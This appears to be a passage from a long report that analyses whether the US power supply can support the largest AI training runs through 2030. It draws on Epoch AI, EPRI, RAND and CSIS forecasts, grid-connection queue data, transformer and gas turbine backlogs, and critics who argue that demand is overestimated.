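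Their total capacity was about 40 GW in 2024. Utilities and analysts mostly forecast growth of 10 to 17% a year, and at 15% the total would reach 90 GW by 2030. About 37 GW of the 2024 capacity served purposes other than AI, such as websites and business software. That part was growing more slowly, and at 8% a year it would reach 60 GW by 2030. This would leave 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023.

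One developer could use only part of that power. Epoch AI estimated that the largest owner of AI chips, then Google, had a third of them and would have a similar share of the power. It assumed that the owner would devote 80% of its share to training, which follows if each year's main run is four times the size of the last and serving the previous model to users takes as much computing as training it did. The new run would then get about 26% of the 30 GW, or 8 GW, which is more than the 6 GW it would need.

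AI gets whatever power other uses leave over, so a small change in the growth rate has a large effect on how much it gets. The table below repeats the calculation for other growth rates, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Annual growth of US data center capacity | Capacity in 2030 | Left for AI | Available for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 GW | 10 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% | 90 GW | 30 GW | 8 GW |
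| 20% | 120 GW | 60 GW | 16 GW |
| 30% | 190 GW | 130 GW | 34 GW |

Epoch AI considered growth of 10 to 30% achievable. After allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs as well, it estimated an 80% confidence range of 2 to 45 GW. That range is compatible with almost any view of how serious the power problem would be. At the bottom of it, the 2030 run could not happen on schedule, and at the top, a developer could power seven such runs.

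The 80% share for training may be too high. In a later article, Epoch AI puts the split of AI power at roughly a third each for training, experiments and serving users. If a developer could give only a third of its power to one run, the central estimate would fall from 8 GW to a little over 3 GW. The two shares are not strictly comparable, though, because a company can fill a new campus with a single training run and later use it to serve customers.

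The calculation also assumes that a run can be split between distant sites. Epoch AI judged the links between those sites to be a smaller obstacle than the power supply.

### Power first, then chips

Epoch AI made similar estimates for three other possible limits: how many chips manufacturers could produce, the supply of training data, and latency, the minimum time that each training step takes however many chips share the work.

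| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power, several campuses | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | depends on the network and the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

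Considering all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that training runs could probably keep growing at their existing pace until 2030, when a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which itself used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. If developers tried to go faster or further, power would probably be the first limit they met.

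In the central estimate, power would limit training only about a year before chips did. Chip production would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 4.5 times the overall figure, and training compute was growing fourfold each year. The ranges overlap so much that chips could become the limit first.

Although Epoch AI forecast that power would be the first limit, it wrote that power "may be more malleable" than chip production, because the energy industry has many more suppliers and has expanded by 100 GW before. It thought suppliers could do so again with three to five years of planning. Chip production depends on a few companies and some very specialized steps, such as the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory.

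### The cost of building the power plants

Developers could also pay for new natural gas plants themselves. Epoch AI estimated that a plant that captures its carbon emissions would cost about $2,500 per kilowatt, or roughly $4,000 for each H100 and its share of the site. Electricity for a nine-month run would add about $2,000. Together, the plant and electricity would add 20% to the $30,000 cost of each chip.

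The cost of power relative to chips would rise by 2030, because the price of computing was falling faster than the power it needed. If the trends of the time continued, a dollar would buy eight times as much computing in 2030, and each unit of computing would need a quarter of the power. Each dollar spent on chips would then require twice as much power, and power would cost 40% as much as the chips.

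The 40% estimate is probably too high. It assumes carbon capture on gas plants, which nobody had used at scale and which a developer in a hurry could do without. With an ordinary gas plant, which costs about $900 per kilowatt and is cheaper to run, the same method gives about 8% in 2024 and 17% in 2030. Epoch AI also counted the full cost of the plant, although a plant lasts much longer than the chips it first powers, and then added electricity at twice the plant's running cost.

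Even 40% would not stop a company ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a cluster. Epoch AI therefore considered almost any amount of power affordable if suppliers could expand at current prices. It doubted this only for expansions beyond about 100 GW. On this reasoning, electricity makes training more expensive but limits it only if companies cannot buy enough power in time.

### Utilities' plans as the measure of supply

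Epoch AI's supply estimates assumed that the power available to data centers would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, and that spending more money could do little to change this. Most of those forecasts describe expected growth, which may be well below what is possible. The researchers acknowledged this, called their figures conservative, and wrote that it was "unclear to us how far power provision for data centers could scale" with an aggressive effort.

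There were reasons to think the power supply could grow much more. Utilities were revising their plans quickly. Georgia Power, for example, had increased its estimate of how much new supply it needed by a factor of 17 in 18 months. From 2000 to 2010, the United States added an average of 25 GW of net gas capacity a year, so the 6 GW training run would need about a quarter of one year's additions at that rate. Gas and solar plants can be built in less than two years once they have permits.

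However, Epoch AI cited long waits for grid connections, transmission lines and transformers, which spending more on power plants would not shorten. It also noted that American developers could not simply outbid other customers, because state regulators oversee what utilities charge.

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes the case for a larger response. Power generation makes up only about 7% of the cost of a data center, so a developer could pay double for faster delivery with little effect on the total. If the largest technology companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of gas generation, the extra money would cover the turbine manufacturers' investment budgets for 20 years. The essay's advice is "Do not underrate the elasticity of supply." This is a good argument about turbines, because manufacturers can make more if someone pays for the factories,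 but it applies less well to a transmission line that needs the consent of every county it crosses.

The result depends more on the assumed growth rate of data center capacity than on any other number in the study. If that rate rises from 15% to 20% a year, the power available for one training run doubles, though power would probably still be the first limit. At 30% a year, one developer could gather 34 GW, enough for a run of about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is slightly more than chip production would allow in the central estimate, so chips would limit training before power did.

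### How others retold the forecast

Press coverage kept Epoch AI's main result. The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030* says in its title that growth could continue, and names power and chips as the biggest obstacles. However, it says a training run on a local power supply "will likely require" 1 to 5 GW. Epoch AI gave that range as the power a campus could get, and said a training run that followed the trend would require 6 GW.

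The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects the largest clusters to draw around 5 GW by 2030, "provided sufficient power is available", and to span several data centers.

*The AI Power Surge*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, examined the whole industry rather than a single training run. CSIS researchers projected spending on generative AI and estimated the chips and electricity that the money would buy. They found the financing manageable. Using Epoch AI's estimates of chip production, they calculated that the industry would need 15 to 50% of the output of TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, which they considered feasible. They judged electricity "the most serious challenge" because in their fastest scenario American generative AI would need 84 GW by 2030, up from 4 GW in 2024.

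The CSIS figure is almost three times the 30 GW that Epoch AI expected to be available for AI. CSIS estimated the industry's demand if investment kept growing at its recent pace, including demand from computing that serves users, while Epoch AI estimated how much power utilities were likely to supply. A gap of more than 50 GW would mean a shortage for the industry as a whole, but a developer that prioritized its largest training run could still find the 6 GW for it.

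## 2024 to 2026: waits for connections, transmission lines, transformers and turbines

Epoch AI's 2024 estimates rested partly on the long waits for grid connections, transmission lines and transformers. The two American figures usually cited for these waits, about 2,600 GW of projects queueing to connect and about five years from application to operation, are for power plants, not data centers. By mid-2026 the queue had shrunk by a quarter, but new gas plants, which Epoch AI had thought developers could build in less than two years, were taking at least four.

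### The 2,600 GW in the queue

Once a year, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, compiles nearly all American grid operators' queues of projects waiting to connect. Its report *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2024) counted nearly 11,600 active projects at the end of 2023, with a combined capacity of 2,598 GW, twice that of all existing American power plants. About 1,030 GW of it was storage, almost all batteries, and only 79 GW was gas.

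The total has fallen ever since. In the next edition, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found 2,290 GW at the end of 2024. The American Public Power Association gives the laboratory's figure for the end of 2025. The latest count is in *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from Interconnection.fyi, the company that collects the laboratory's data.

| Date | All projects | Gas |
|---|---|---|
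| End of 2023 | 2,598 GW | 79 GW |
| End of 2024 | 2,290 GW | 136 GW |
| End of 2025 | 2,061 GW | 253 GW |
| June 2026 | 1,919 GW | 305 GW |

Other compilers get somewhat different totals. S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, puts the total at 1,740 GW for June 2026. The old figure of 2,600 GW is still being cited, though. According to *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026), a Goldman Sachs report gave it as the current size of the queue in October 2026.

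Changes to operators' rules explain much of the decline. PJM, the largest American grid operator, which serves an area from Chicago to New Jersey, stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 to work through its backlog. Its queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global's August 2026 analysis. Then 715 new projects totaling more than 200 GW qualified for the first round of studies under new rules. Elsewhere, many developers withdrew their requests in late 2025, probably in part because of changes in tax law, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)*.

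The total also doesn't show how much firm capacity is waiting. PJM counts solar at 13% of its nominal capacity and gas at 78%, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. At those ratings, the firm capacity of the solar and gas plants in the queue rose from about 200 GW at the end of 2023 to about 330 GW in June 2026, even though their nominal capacity fell. The ratings vary by region, but the useful capacity in a queue can grow while the queue shrinks.

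### Why most queued plants are never built

Only 13% of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. A power plant needs land, permits, equipment, lenders and a buyer for its electricity as well as a place in the queue. Since applying is cheap, many developers apply before looking for the rest. Some request connections for the same plant at several points on the grid to find out where connecting would be cheapest.

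Late withdrawals are the most disruptive because they can force the grid operator to repeat its studies of later applicants. Some of those applicants may then face higher bills and withdraw too, which can lead to more repeated studies. Operators now study projects in groups to reduce this repetition, but a withdrawal can still raise costs for the projects left in the group.

In 2024, more than a third of the withdrawals whose stage is known came in the last two stages of the process. By the end of that year, developers had withdrawn 43% of the capacity with signed agreements from 2000 to 2021. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that PJM has lost about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements since 2020, including 13.5 GW of gas. Most of these projects failed because of permits, late equipment or financing.

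Actual construction is therefore a better guide to supply than the queue. American developers added 53 GW in 2025 and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar, batteries and wind make up 93% of the 2026 plans. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the country gains only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, and expect 21 GW of new data centers in 2026. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells the model behind these estimates, but the EIA's breakdown also suggests that little firm capacity is being added.

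### The median of about five years

The median plant completed in 2008 had applied for a grid connection 22 months earlier. The median wait rose to 36 months for plants completed in 2015 and 55 months for those completed in 2024. Interconnection.fyi puts it at about 66 months for 2025 and about 58 months for the first half of 2026. Waits may be starting to shorten, but the 2026 figure covers only half a year.

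Studies account for less than half of the wait. Plants completed in 2024 took a median of 35 months to go from a signed connection agreement to operation, up from 19 months in 2015. During that time the developer finds a buyer and obtains permits and equipment, while the utility builds its part of the connection. Subtracting the 35 months from the median for the whole wait leaves about 20 months for the studies, but this is only a rough figure because the two medians come from different samples. Faster studies would help, but a plant that gets its agreement a year earlier may still have to wait for its transformer.

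The national median is also too low for most of the country. Texas supplied 55% of the plants in the 2024 sample, which has no data from New England or from MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. The Texas operator, ERCOT, connects plants without first upgrading the wider network and cuts their output when lines are full. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* reports that projects that reached construction in 2025 had spent an average of 2.9 years in the queue in Texas, compared with more than seven years in California and New York.

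### Waits for large consumers

Berkeley Lab's count leaves out data centers, so there is less evidence on how long they wait. CSIS reported in early 2025 that data centers in Northern Virginia waited up to seven years for power. In 2022, Dominion had told developers there that some might wait until 2026, about four years. Both figures are worst cases from the most crowded American market, not national averages.

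Developers usually ask for power within about two years, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In the article, Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh predicts that 50 to 60% of data center projects will miss the dates their developers hope for. Utilities rarely connect a customer they cannot serve reliably, so the customer either waits or accepts a flexible connection.

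Applications to connect to the grid have grown far beyond what developers could build. In Texas, large consumers had asked to connect 63 GW by the end of 2024. Clean Power Press (2026) gives a later total of 226 GW, about 77% of it for data centers, and reports that applicants filed 198 GW in the first quarter of 2026. These two later figures are consistent only if the 226 GW total predates most of those filings or if many applicants withdrew. That total is more than two and a half times the Texas grid's record peak demand of 86 GW.

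Many of the requests are duplicates. A developer that wants one data center campus can apply in several places, as power plant developers do, and keep the site that gets power first. The utility then has to study a gigawatt of demand that will never arrive, and may plan lines and power plants for it. To protect themselves, utilities increasingly ask for deposits, letters of credit or a promise to pay for the power whether or not the data center uses it.

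Utilities can also postpone an agreed connection date. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a data center 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers or network upgrades will not be ready sooner. The utility often pays no penalty. Ontiveros and colleagues say such delays are common among data center operators but do not give a number of cases.

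Local opposition and state policy can also delay projects. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Such counts can understate grid delays, because a public fight over zoning is much easier to count than a date that a utility has postponed without publicity. In July, New York paused environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*.

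### Transmission lines

As a rule of thumb, a new long-distance transmission line in the United States takes about ten years to complete. Most of that time passes before construction, while the developer obtains permits along the whole route and agreements with landowners, and the states involved settle who pays. The ten-year figure has weaker support than the queue statistics because it is based on a small number of very different projects.

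The backlog follows more than two decades of little growth in demand, when American utilities had spare capacity after expanding their grids in the 1980s and 1990s. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov that the industry "got out of practice" at building. In a survey that Works in Progress cites, power plant developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay. Congestion and other grid inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before. Congestion occurs when full lines force operators to run expensive local plants.

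There is little sign that the wait has shortened since 2024. In July 2026 the Department of Energy still saw a "pressing need" for more transmission, and named data centers among the reasons. However, a campus does not always need a new long-distance line, because its developer can choose a site beside an existing one. The utility may then only have to build a substation and a few miles of local line.

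### Transformers and circuit breakers

A gigawatt campus and the power plant that would supply it both need large transformers and circuit breakers, so they compete for the same factories' output.

The transformers that connect a power plant to the grid used to take about 18 months to arrive. By June 2026 the wait was three to four years, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

Manufacturers are adding capacity, but slowly. *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030. GE Vernova has bought the transformer maker Prolec GE, and in October 2026 it agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal casing. Acquisitions give GE Vernova more control over its supplies but do not by themselves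 add transformers to the market.

### Heavy gas turbines

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, dominate the market for the large turbines in gas power plants. In early 2025 they already had orders running past 2028, and CSIS estimated that a plant was unlikely to run before 2030 if its owner ordered a turbine then. By July 2026, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Siemens Energy quoted waits of three years or more.

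The turbine capacity GE Vernova had under contract nearly doubled in a year, from 62 GW at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 122 GW a year later (GE Vernova, 2026). The company had expected to approach 70 GW by December 2025, according to Utility Dive, but ended that year with 83 GW. GE Vernova (2026) forecast at least 130 GW by the end of December 2026. These totals combine firm orders with slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule for a customer that has not yet placed an order.

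GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of turbines in the second quarter of 2026 and signed contracts for another 20 GW, according to Jaffe (2026). At that rate of shipment, it would need ten years to deliver everything under contract, so delivery dates in 2031 are realistic only if it roughly doubles its output.

The other manufacturers are in a similar position. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in August 2026, after booking 15 GW in three months. Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines on order and plans to double its manufacturing capacity, according to Penrod's *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (2026). Sonal Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026) reports that the shortage has also brought Ansaldo Energia, a smaller Italian manufacturer, back to the American market.

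Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last through 2035, according to Penrod's *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026). SemiAnalysis has warned that orders may be at a temporary peak. It also reports that many more turbines have come up for resale, which suggests that some buyers ordered more than they needed or lost their projects. A developer willing to pay for another buyer's place in the queue can get a turbine earlier than the manufacturers' delivery dates. Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells also arrive sooner.

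In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that a gas plant would take about two years, which was then the norm. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues now put the total at four years or more, and up to six for the most efficient type. Gas was expected to be a quick way around the grid's delays, but the rush of orders has lengthened the wait for new plants.

### A 1 GW campus that applies in December 2026

These waits matter to a developer only in combination. The schedule below gives rough durations for a new campus that would take all its power from the grid.

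| Step | Duration | Finished if each step waits for the last | Finished if all start at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and agreement | 2.5 years | mid-2029 | mid-2029 |
| Transformers and breakers | 3.5 years | end of 2032 | mid-2030 |
| Local transmission line | 4 years | end of 2036 | end of 2030 |
| New gas plant | 5 years | end of 2041 | end of 2031 |
| Campus | 2 years | end of 2043 | end of 2028 |

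The 2.5 years for the study is Berkeley Lab's long-run median for power plants above 20 MW, used here because there is no comparable figure for large consumers. It may be too short, since power plants that signed agreements in 2025 had waited well over three years. The four years for a local line come from Dominion's 2022 warning. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to date the construction of the largest American campuses, and finds that they can reach 1 GW within two years of breaking ground. Some of its dates are projections, so the two years represent what a fast builder can do.

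A developer would overlap these steps, which would take 17 years if done one after another. It can order transformers and start on the buildings while the study is under way, at the risk of having to move them if the application fails. If everything starts at once, the campus has full power after five years, because the gas plant takes that long.

Work on a local line usually can't start until the study is finished, because the study determines which line the utility has to build. Together the two steps take 6.5 years, until mid-2033, close to the seven years CSIS reported for Northern Virginia. If the region needs a new long-distance line, the date moves to the end of 2036 or later.

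The choice of site therefore matters more than the speed of construction. On a site with spare lines in a region with spare firm capacity, the longest wait is for transformers, and the campus could run from mid-2030. Where the region is short of generation, the wait for a turbine delays the campus until the end of 2031. PJM is already short of generation, and its capacity auction for 2027–2028 fell about 6.5 GW below the reserve target, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Where the lines are full, the date is mid-2033 even if every turbine and transformer arrives early.

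If the developer started building at once, the campus would be finished at the end of 2028 and would then wait 1.5 to 4.5 years for full power. The power needed for the largest training runs has been more than doubling each year. At that rate, even after the shorter wait, a campus big enough for the largest run at the end of 2028 would have only about a third of the power needed for the largest run in mid-2030.

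The schedule applies to a developer starting from nothing. Developers of many of the campuses due to open in 2027 and 2028 joined a connection queue years ago, and a company can save time by buying a site that already has a connection agreement. Such sites are scarce, so the fastest-growing developers have also looked for power that does not depend on the grid.

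## 2025: forecasts of how much power training would need

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* named power as the likely first limit on training because a 6 GW run would strain what the grid could supply. In 2025, forecasters concentrated on how much power developers would want if training kept growing, and mostly left open whether anyone could deliver it. Their central figures for 2030 were 8 to 9 GW, and the AI developer Anthropic expected to need 5 GW for a single run as early as 2028.

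### The white paper's three inputs

The most detailed forecast is *Scaling Intelligence*, the white paper that Epoch AI wrote for EPRI in August 2025. It assumes that compute keeps growing at its historical rate of 4.2-fold a year (3.6 to 4.9) and divides that rate by new estimates of the growth in hardware efficiency and run length.

The researchers averaged the two historical trends in chip efficiency, 26% and 40% a year, to get 33%. Nvidia's B200 is closer to the slower trend. It delivers 62% more computation per watt than the H100, which it succeeded after two years, a gain of 27% a year. The upper value of 52% adds the one-time doubling from a switch to 8-bit numbers. Developers may gain less than a doubling, because lower precision can make training less effective or leave more of the chip's speed unused.

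Run length is the input where the paper departs from the past trend. Runs had been getting 26 to 50% longer each year, and many already took around 100 days. At 26% a year they would last 400 days within six years, about the length at which a developer would do better to start later with better chips. The paper therefore assumes growth of 10 to 20% a year, which raises its forecast of the power needed. At 15%, a run in 2030 would take about 200 days.

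A simulation then repeatedly drew random values for the three rates. In the median result, power grows 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results lay between 2.2 and 2.9. From about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, power would reach 4 GW after five years of 2.2-fold growth, or 16 GW after five years of 2.9-fold growth. The paper gives this range for the largest run of 2030, and a range of 1 to 2 GW for 2028.

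The researchers got the 80 MW starting figure by fitting a trend line through the five largest models at each date and raising it somewhat to represent the very largest run. Even so, Grok 3 had already used a 150 MW site, and starting from that figure would almost double the range, to between 8 and 31 GW.

### A low case and a high case

With each input at the middle of its range, the largest training run of 2030 needs 9 GW. The low case uses the value of each input that gives the lowest power, so power grows 1.97-fold a year (3.6 ÷ 1.52 ÷ 1.2) and reaches 2.4 GW in 2030. In the high case, power grows 3.35-fold a year (4.9 ÷ 1.33 ÷ 1.1) and reaches 34 GW. Both results lie outside the published range because a random draw rarely produces three extreme values together.

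| Input (growth per year) | Low case | High case | Power in 2030 if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6-fold | 4.9-fold | 4.2 to 19 GW |
| Hardware efficiency | 52% | 33% | 6.4 to 13 GW |
| Run length | 20% | 10% | 7.2 to 11 GW |
| All three together | | | 2.4 to 34 GW |

Compute growth affects the forecast most, changing it by a factor of almost five, compared with two for efficiency and one and a half for run length.

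The three rates also affect each other. Power for the largest runs had grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018, the rate at the low end of the forecast. If power keeps growing at that rate while efficiency and run length grow at their middle rates, compute can grow 3.6-fold a year, but the largest run of 2030 would be less than half the size that the 4.2-fold trend implies. Power would reach 16 GW only if developers expanded their clusters faster than before to make up for the limit on run length. EPRI considers such growth rates less likely to be achievable, and its paper does not model the power supply in detail.

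### RAND, the supercomputer study and Anthropic

In January 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, extrapolated the growth in training compute. It found that training could demand up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. That is growth of 2.8-fold a year between those dates, close to the top of the white paper's range. RAND also projected that all AI data centers in the world would need 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030, according to its newsletter *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025).

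*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), an Epoch AI study from April 2025, examined machines instead of models. It used public data on some 500 AI supercomputers, meaning systems on one campus that can train large models, and fitted trends to the 57 that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The leading machine of early 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, needed 13 MW. By March 2025 xAI had enlarged its Memphis system to 200,000 chips and about 300 MW. Power had doubled roughly every 13 months. If that trend continued, the leading machine would need 9 GW in June 2030, after almost five more doublings. The growth rate has a 90% confidence interval of 1.6- to 2.2-fold a year, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of 3.5 to 19 GW.

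This 9 GW matches the middle of the white paper's inputs partly by coincidence, because Pilz and colleagues start from nearly four times as much power and assume slower growth. They also measure the power of a whole system, which a training run need not fill. They estimate that the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

Pilz and colleagues thought that a 2 GW system in 2028 was likely feasible, but that a 9 GW system in 2030 would probably face severe permitting and equipment problems. They were less worried about chips and money. The 2030 system would need two million chips, at most 27% of a year's production, and $200 billion of hardware. They concluded that power would probably be the main constraint, mainly because no known industrial site used several gigawatts. They did not estimate how much power a campus could get.

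The highest figure for 2028 came from a developer, Anthropic. Its *Build AI in America* (July 2025) projected that the company would use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, provided the United States "unlocks its energy sector's potential". The 5 GW figure is at least two and a half times the white paper's for 2028. The growth rate it implies is less unusual. Power would have to grow 2.4- to 3.2-fold a year to get from Grok 3's 150 MW in early 2025 to 5 GW at some point in 2028.

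Unlike outside forecasters, Anthropic knew its own plans. It was also asking the government for faster permits and grid connections, and a large estimate supported that request. According to EPRI, the company had earlier predicted that frontier training runs would need 5 GW by 2027, on a cluster spread over several sites. Its July estimate gave the same figure for 2028.

| Author | Quantity measured | Year | Figure | Method |
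|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, quoted by TweakTown | Training at a single location | 2028 | up to 1 GW | Trend in training compute |
| | | 2030 | 8 GW | |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputer, on one campus | June 2028 | 2 GW | Trend in the power of leading systems |
| | | June 2030 | 9 GW | |
| Anthropic | One training run in one data center | 2027 | 2 GW | Company's own projection |
| | | 2028 | 5 GW | |
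| EPRI | Largest training run, on one or more sites | 2028 | 1 to 2 GW | Trends in compute, efficiency and run length |
| | | 2030 | 4 to 16 GW | |
| RAND | All AI data centers, worldwide | 2030 | 327 GW | Trend in AI chip supply |
| Anthropic | All AI in the United States | 2028 | at least 50 GW | Outside forecasts and own research |
| EPRI | All AI in the United States | 2030 | over 50 GW | Trends in chips and investment |

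The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Konstantin Pilz was lead author on both RAND's report and the supercomputer study, Epoch AI researchers worked on both the study and the white paper, and all the forecasts extrapolate from the same few years of rapid growth.

### Why a total is not the size of a run

RAND's total for 2030 is about 40 times its own figure for the largest training site. Anthropic explains why total demand can be so much larger than the demand of a single training run. If one run needs 5 GW in 2028 and a handful of American companies compete at the frontier, together they need 20 to 25 GW, spread over several locations. Inference, the use of finished models to answer requests, is likely to need at least as much again. Data centers for inference can be smaller and spread across the country, so a total of 50 GW does not require an extraordinarily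 large campus.

According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, a frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it is under way. The share should rise, because training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity only 2.3-fold. The white paper projects that in 2030 the largest run will draw 4 to 16 GW, out of more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide.

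RAND's projection and one of EPRI's scenarios both assume that AI chip production grows about 70% a year, but the scenario reaches only 140 GW worldwide in 2030, far below RAND's total. Much of the gap comes from their figures for 2025. RAND counted 10.7 GW at the beginning of the year and expected another 10 GW within twelve months, whereas EPRI's white paper takes 10 GW as the level for 2025. TweakTown mistook RAND's expected addition for the total when it wrote in a title that AI would need 10 gigawatts "by 2025".

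Other well-known totals also differ in what they cover. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives 20 to 30 GW for American AI data centers in late 2027. Berkeley Lab's range of 74 to 132 GW for 2028, which Anthropic cites, includes data centers that do no AI work. SemiAnalysis forecast 56 GW for American AI in 2028, but counted only IT power.

### The case that forecasters overestimated demand

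In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Senior officials believed it, and companies built hundreds of power plants that the country did not need. Data centers still used only 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that forecasters were repeating this mistake and that it could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of overbuilding.

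Lovins pointed out that forecasts had risen much faster than national consumption. US use of grid electricity fell in 2023 and rose by 2% in 2024, when data centers' share rose from 4.4% to 4.5%. In Northern Virginia, developers had contracts for 40 GW of new data centers, about eight times the load already there, and Lovins expected many proposed sites would never be built. Forecasters also rarely know when a site will switch from training to inference, which Lovins described as a much lighter and more sporadic load.

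The consulting firm London Economics International (2025) found that meeting projections of American data center demand would take more chips than the world's manufacturers could supply, given demand from other countries. It took this as further evidence that developers request more grid connections than they plan to use. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, also compared reports of "explosive" growth with empirical data. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) notes that overestimates leave other customers paying for unused plants, while underestimates raise the risk of blackouts.

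These are good reasons to distrust a utility's total when it consists of connection requests, but they apply less to the forecasts for a single run, which are based on the size of past models and machines. National consumption is also a poor guide to the largest run. A 5 GW cluster running constantly would use about 1% of American electricity, so it could be very hard to supply at one site and still barely show in the national figures. Lovins cites an International Energy Agency estimate that training all large models since 2020 had used about 0.1% of the world's data center electricity. That estimate is a poor guide too, because it adds up energy over years and doesn't measure peak power.

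EPRI's totals start from chip production and companies' investment, so they do not depend on connection requests either. They do depend on how long the investment boom lasts. American AI would need about 50 GW in 2030 if AI investment grew by 40% a year, but 30 GW if it grew by 5% a year, the rate Bloomberg Intelligence expected.

### Better algorithms and reasoning models

Early in 2025 the sceptics could point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of Llama's training compute, on a cluster that needed only around 3 MW. If developers could get the same results with so much less compute, they might not need gigawatt sites.

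EPRI replies that such savings are nothing new. Over the previous decade, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, but the largest runs had kept growing because developers used the savings to train more capable models. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, every large American cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment. Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* also reports that the alarm faded within months, and cites record rate requests from utilities and a backlog of turbine orders. Investment and orders are weak evidence against Lovins, though, because a bubble would produce them too. EPRI's argument depends on larger runs continuing to produce better models. The white paper concedes that if the benefits of scale levelled off, more efficient algorithms would bring developers to that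 point sooner, but it found little evidence of levelling off.

The other technical objection was that developers might stop enlarging their training runs. By late 2024 the press was reporting that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of mostly human-written text, was "hitting a wall". Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved with more computation at the time of use, so developers might use their chips for inference instead.

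The white paper gives several reasons to expect otherwise. Reasoning models need their own training and improve with more of it. Developers had enough text for several more years of growth, as well as images, video and audio. Heavier use also makes training more worthwhile, because a better-trained model can do the same work with less computation per request. A simplified model by Epoch AI researchers suggests that developers should spend about equally on training and inference.

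These arguments are more about how much compute training will use than where that compute has to be. The paper notes that reasoning training may use different infrastructure from pretraining, which could make it easier to spread over several sites. Total demand could then keep growing while the need for a single huge campus grew more slowly.

Cost may slow growth even if the technical objections are wrong. The cost of training a frontier model had risen 2.4-fold a year, and on that trend a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. EPRI expects fourfold annual growth in compute to end at some point, "almost certainly by the 2030s", and calls the timing the main uncertainty. If compute only tripled each year from 2025, with efficiency and run length at their middle values, the largest run of 2030 would need 1.7 GW instead of 9 GW.

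## 2024 to 2026: gas generation at the data center

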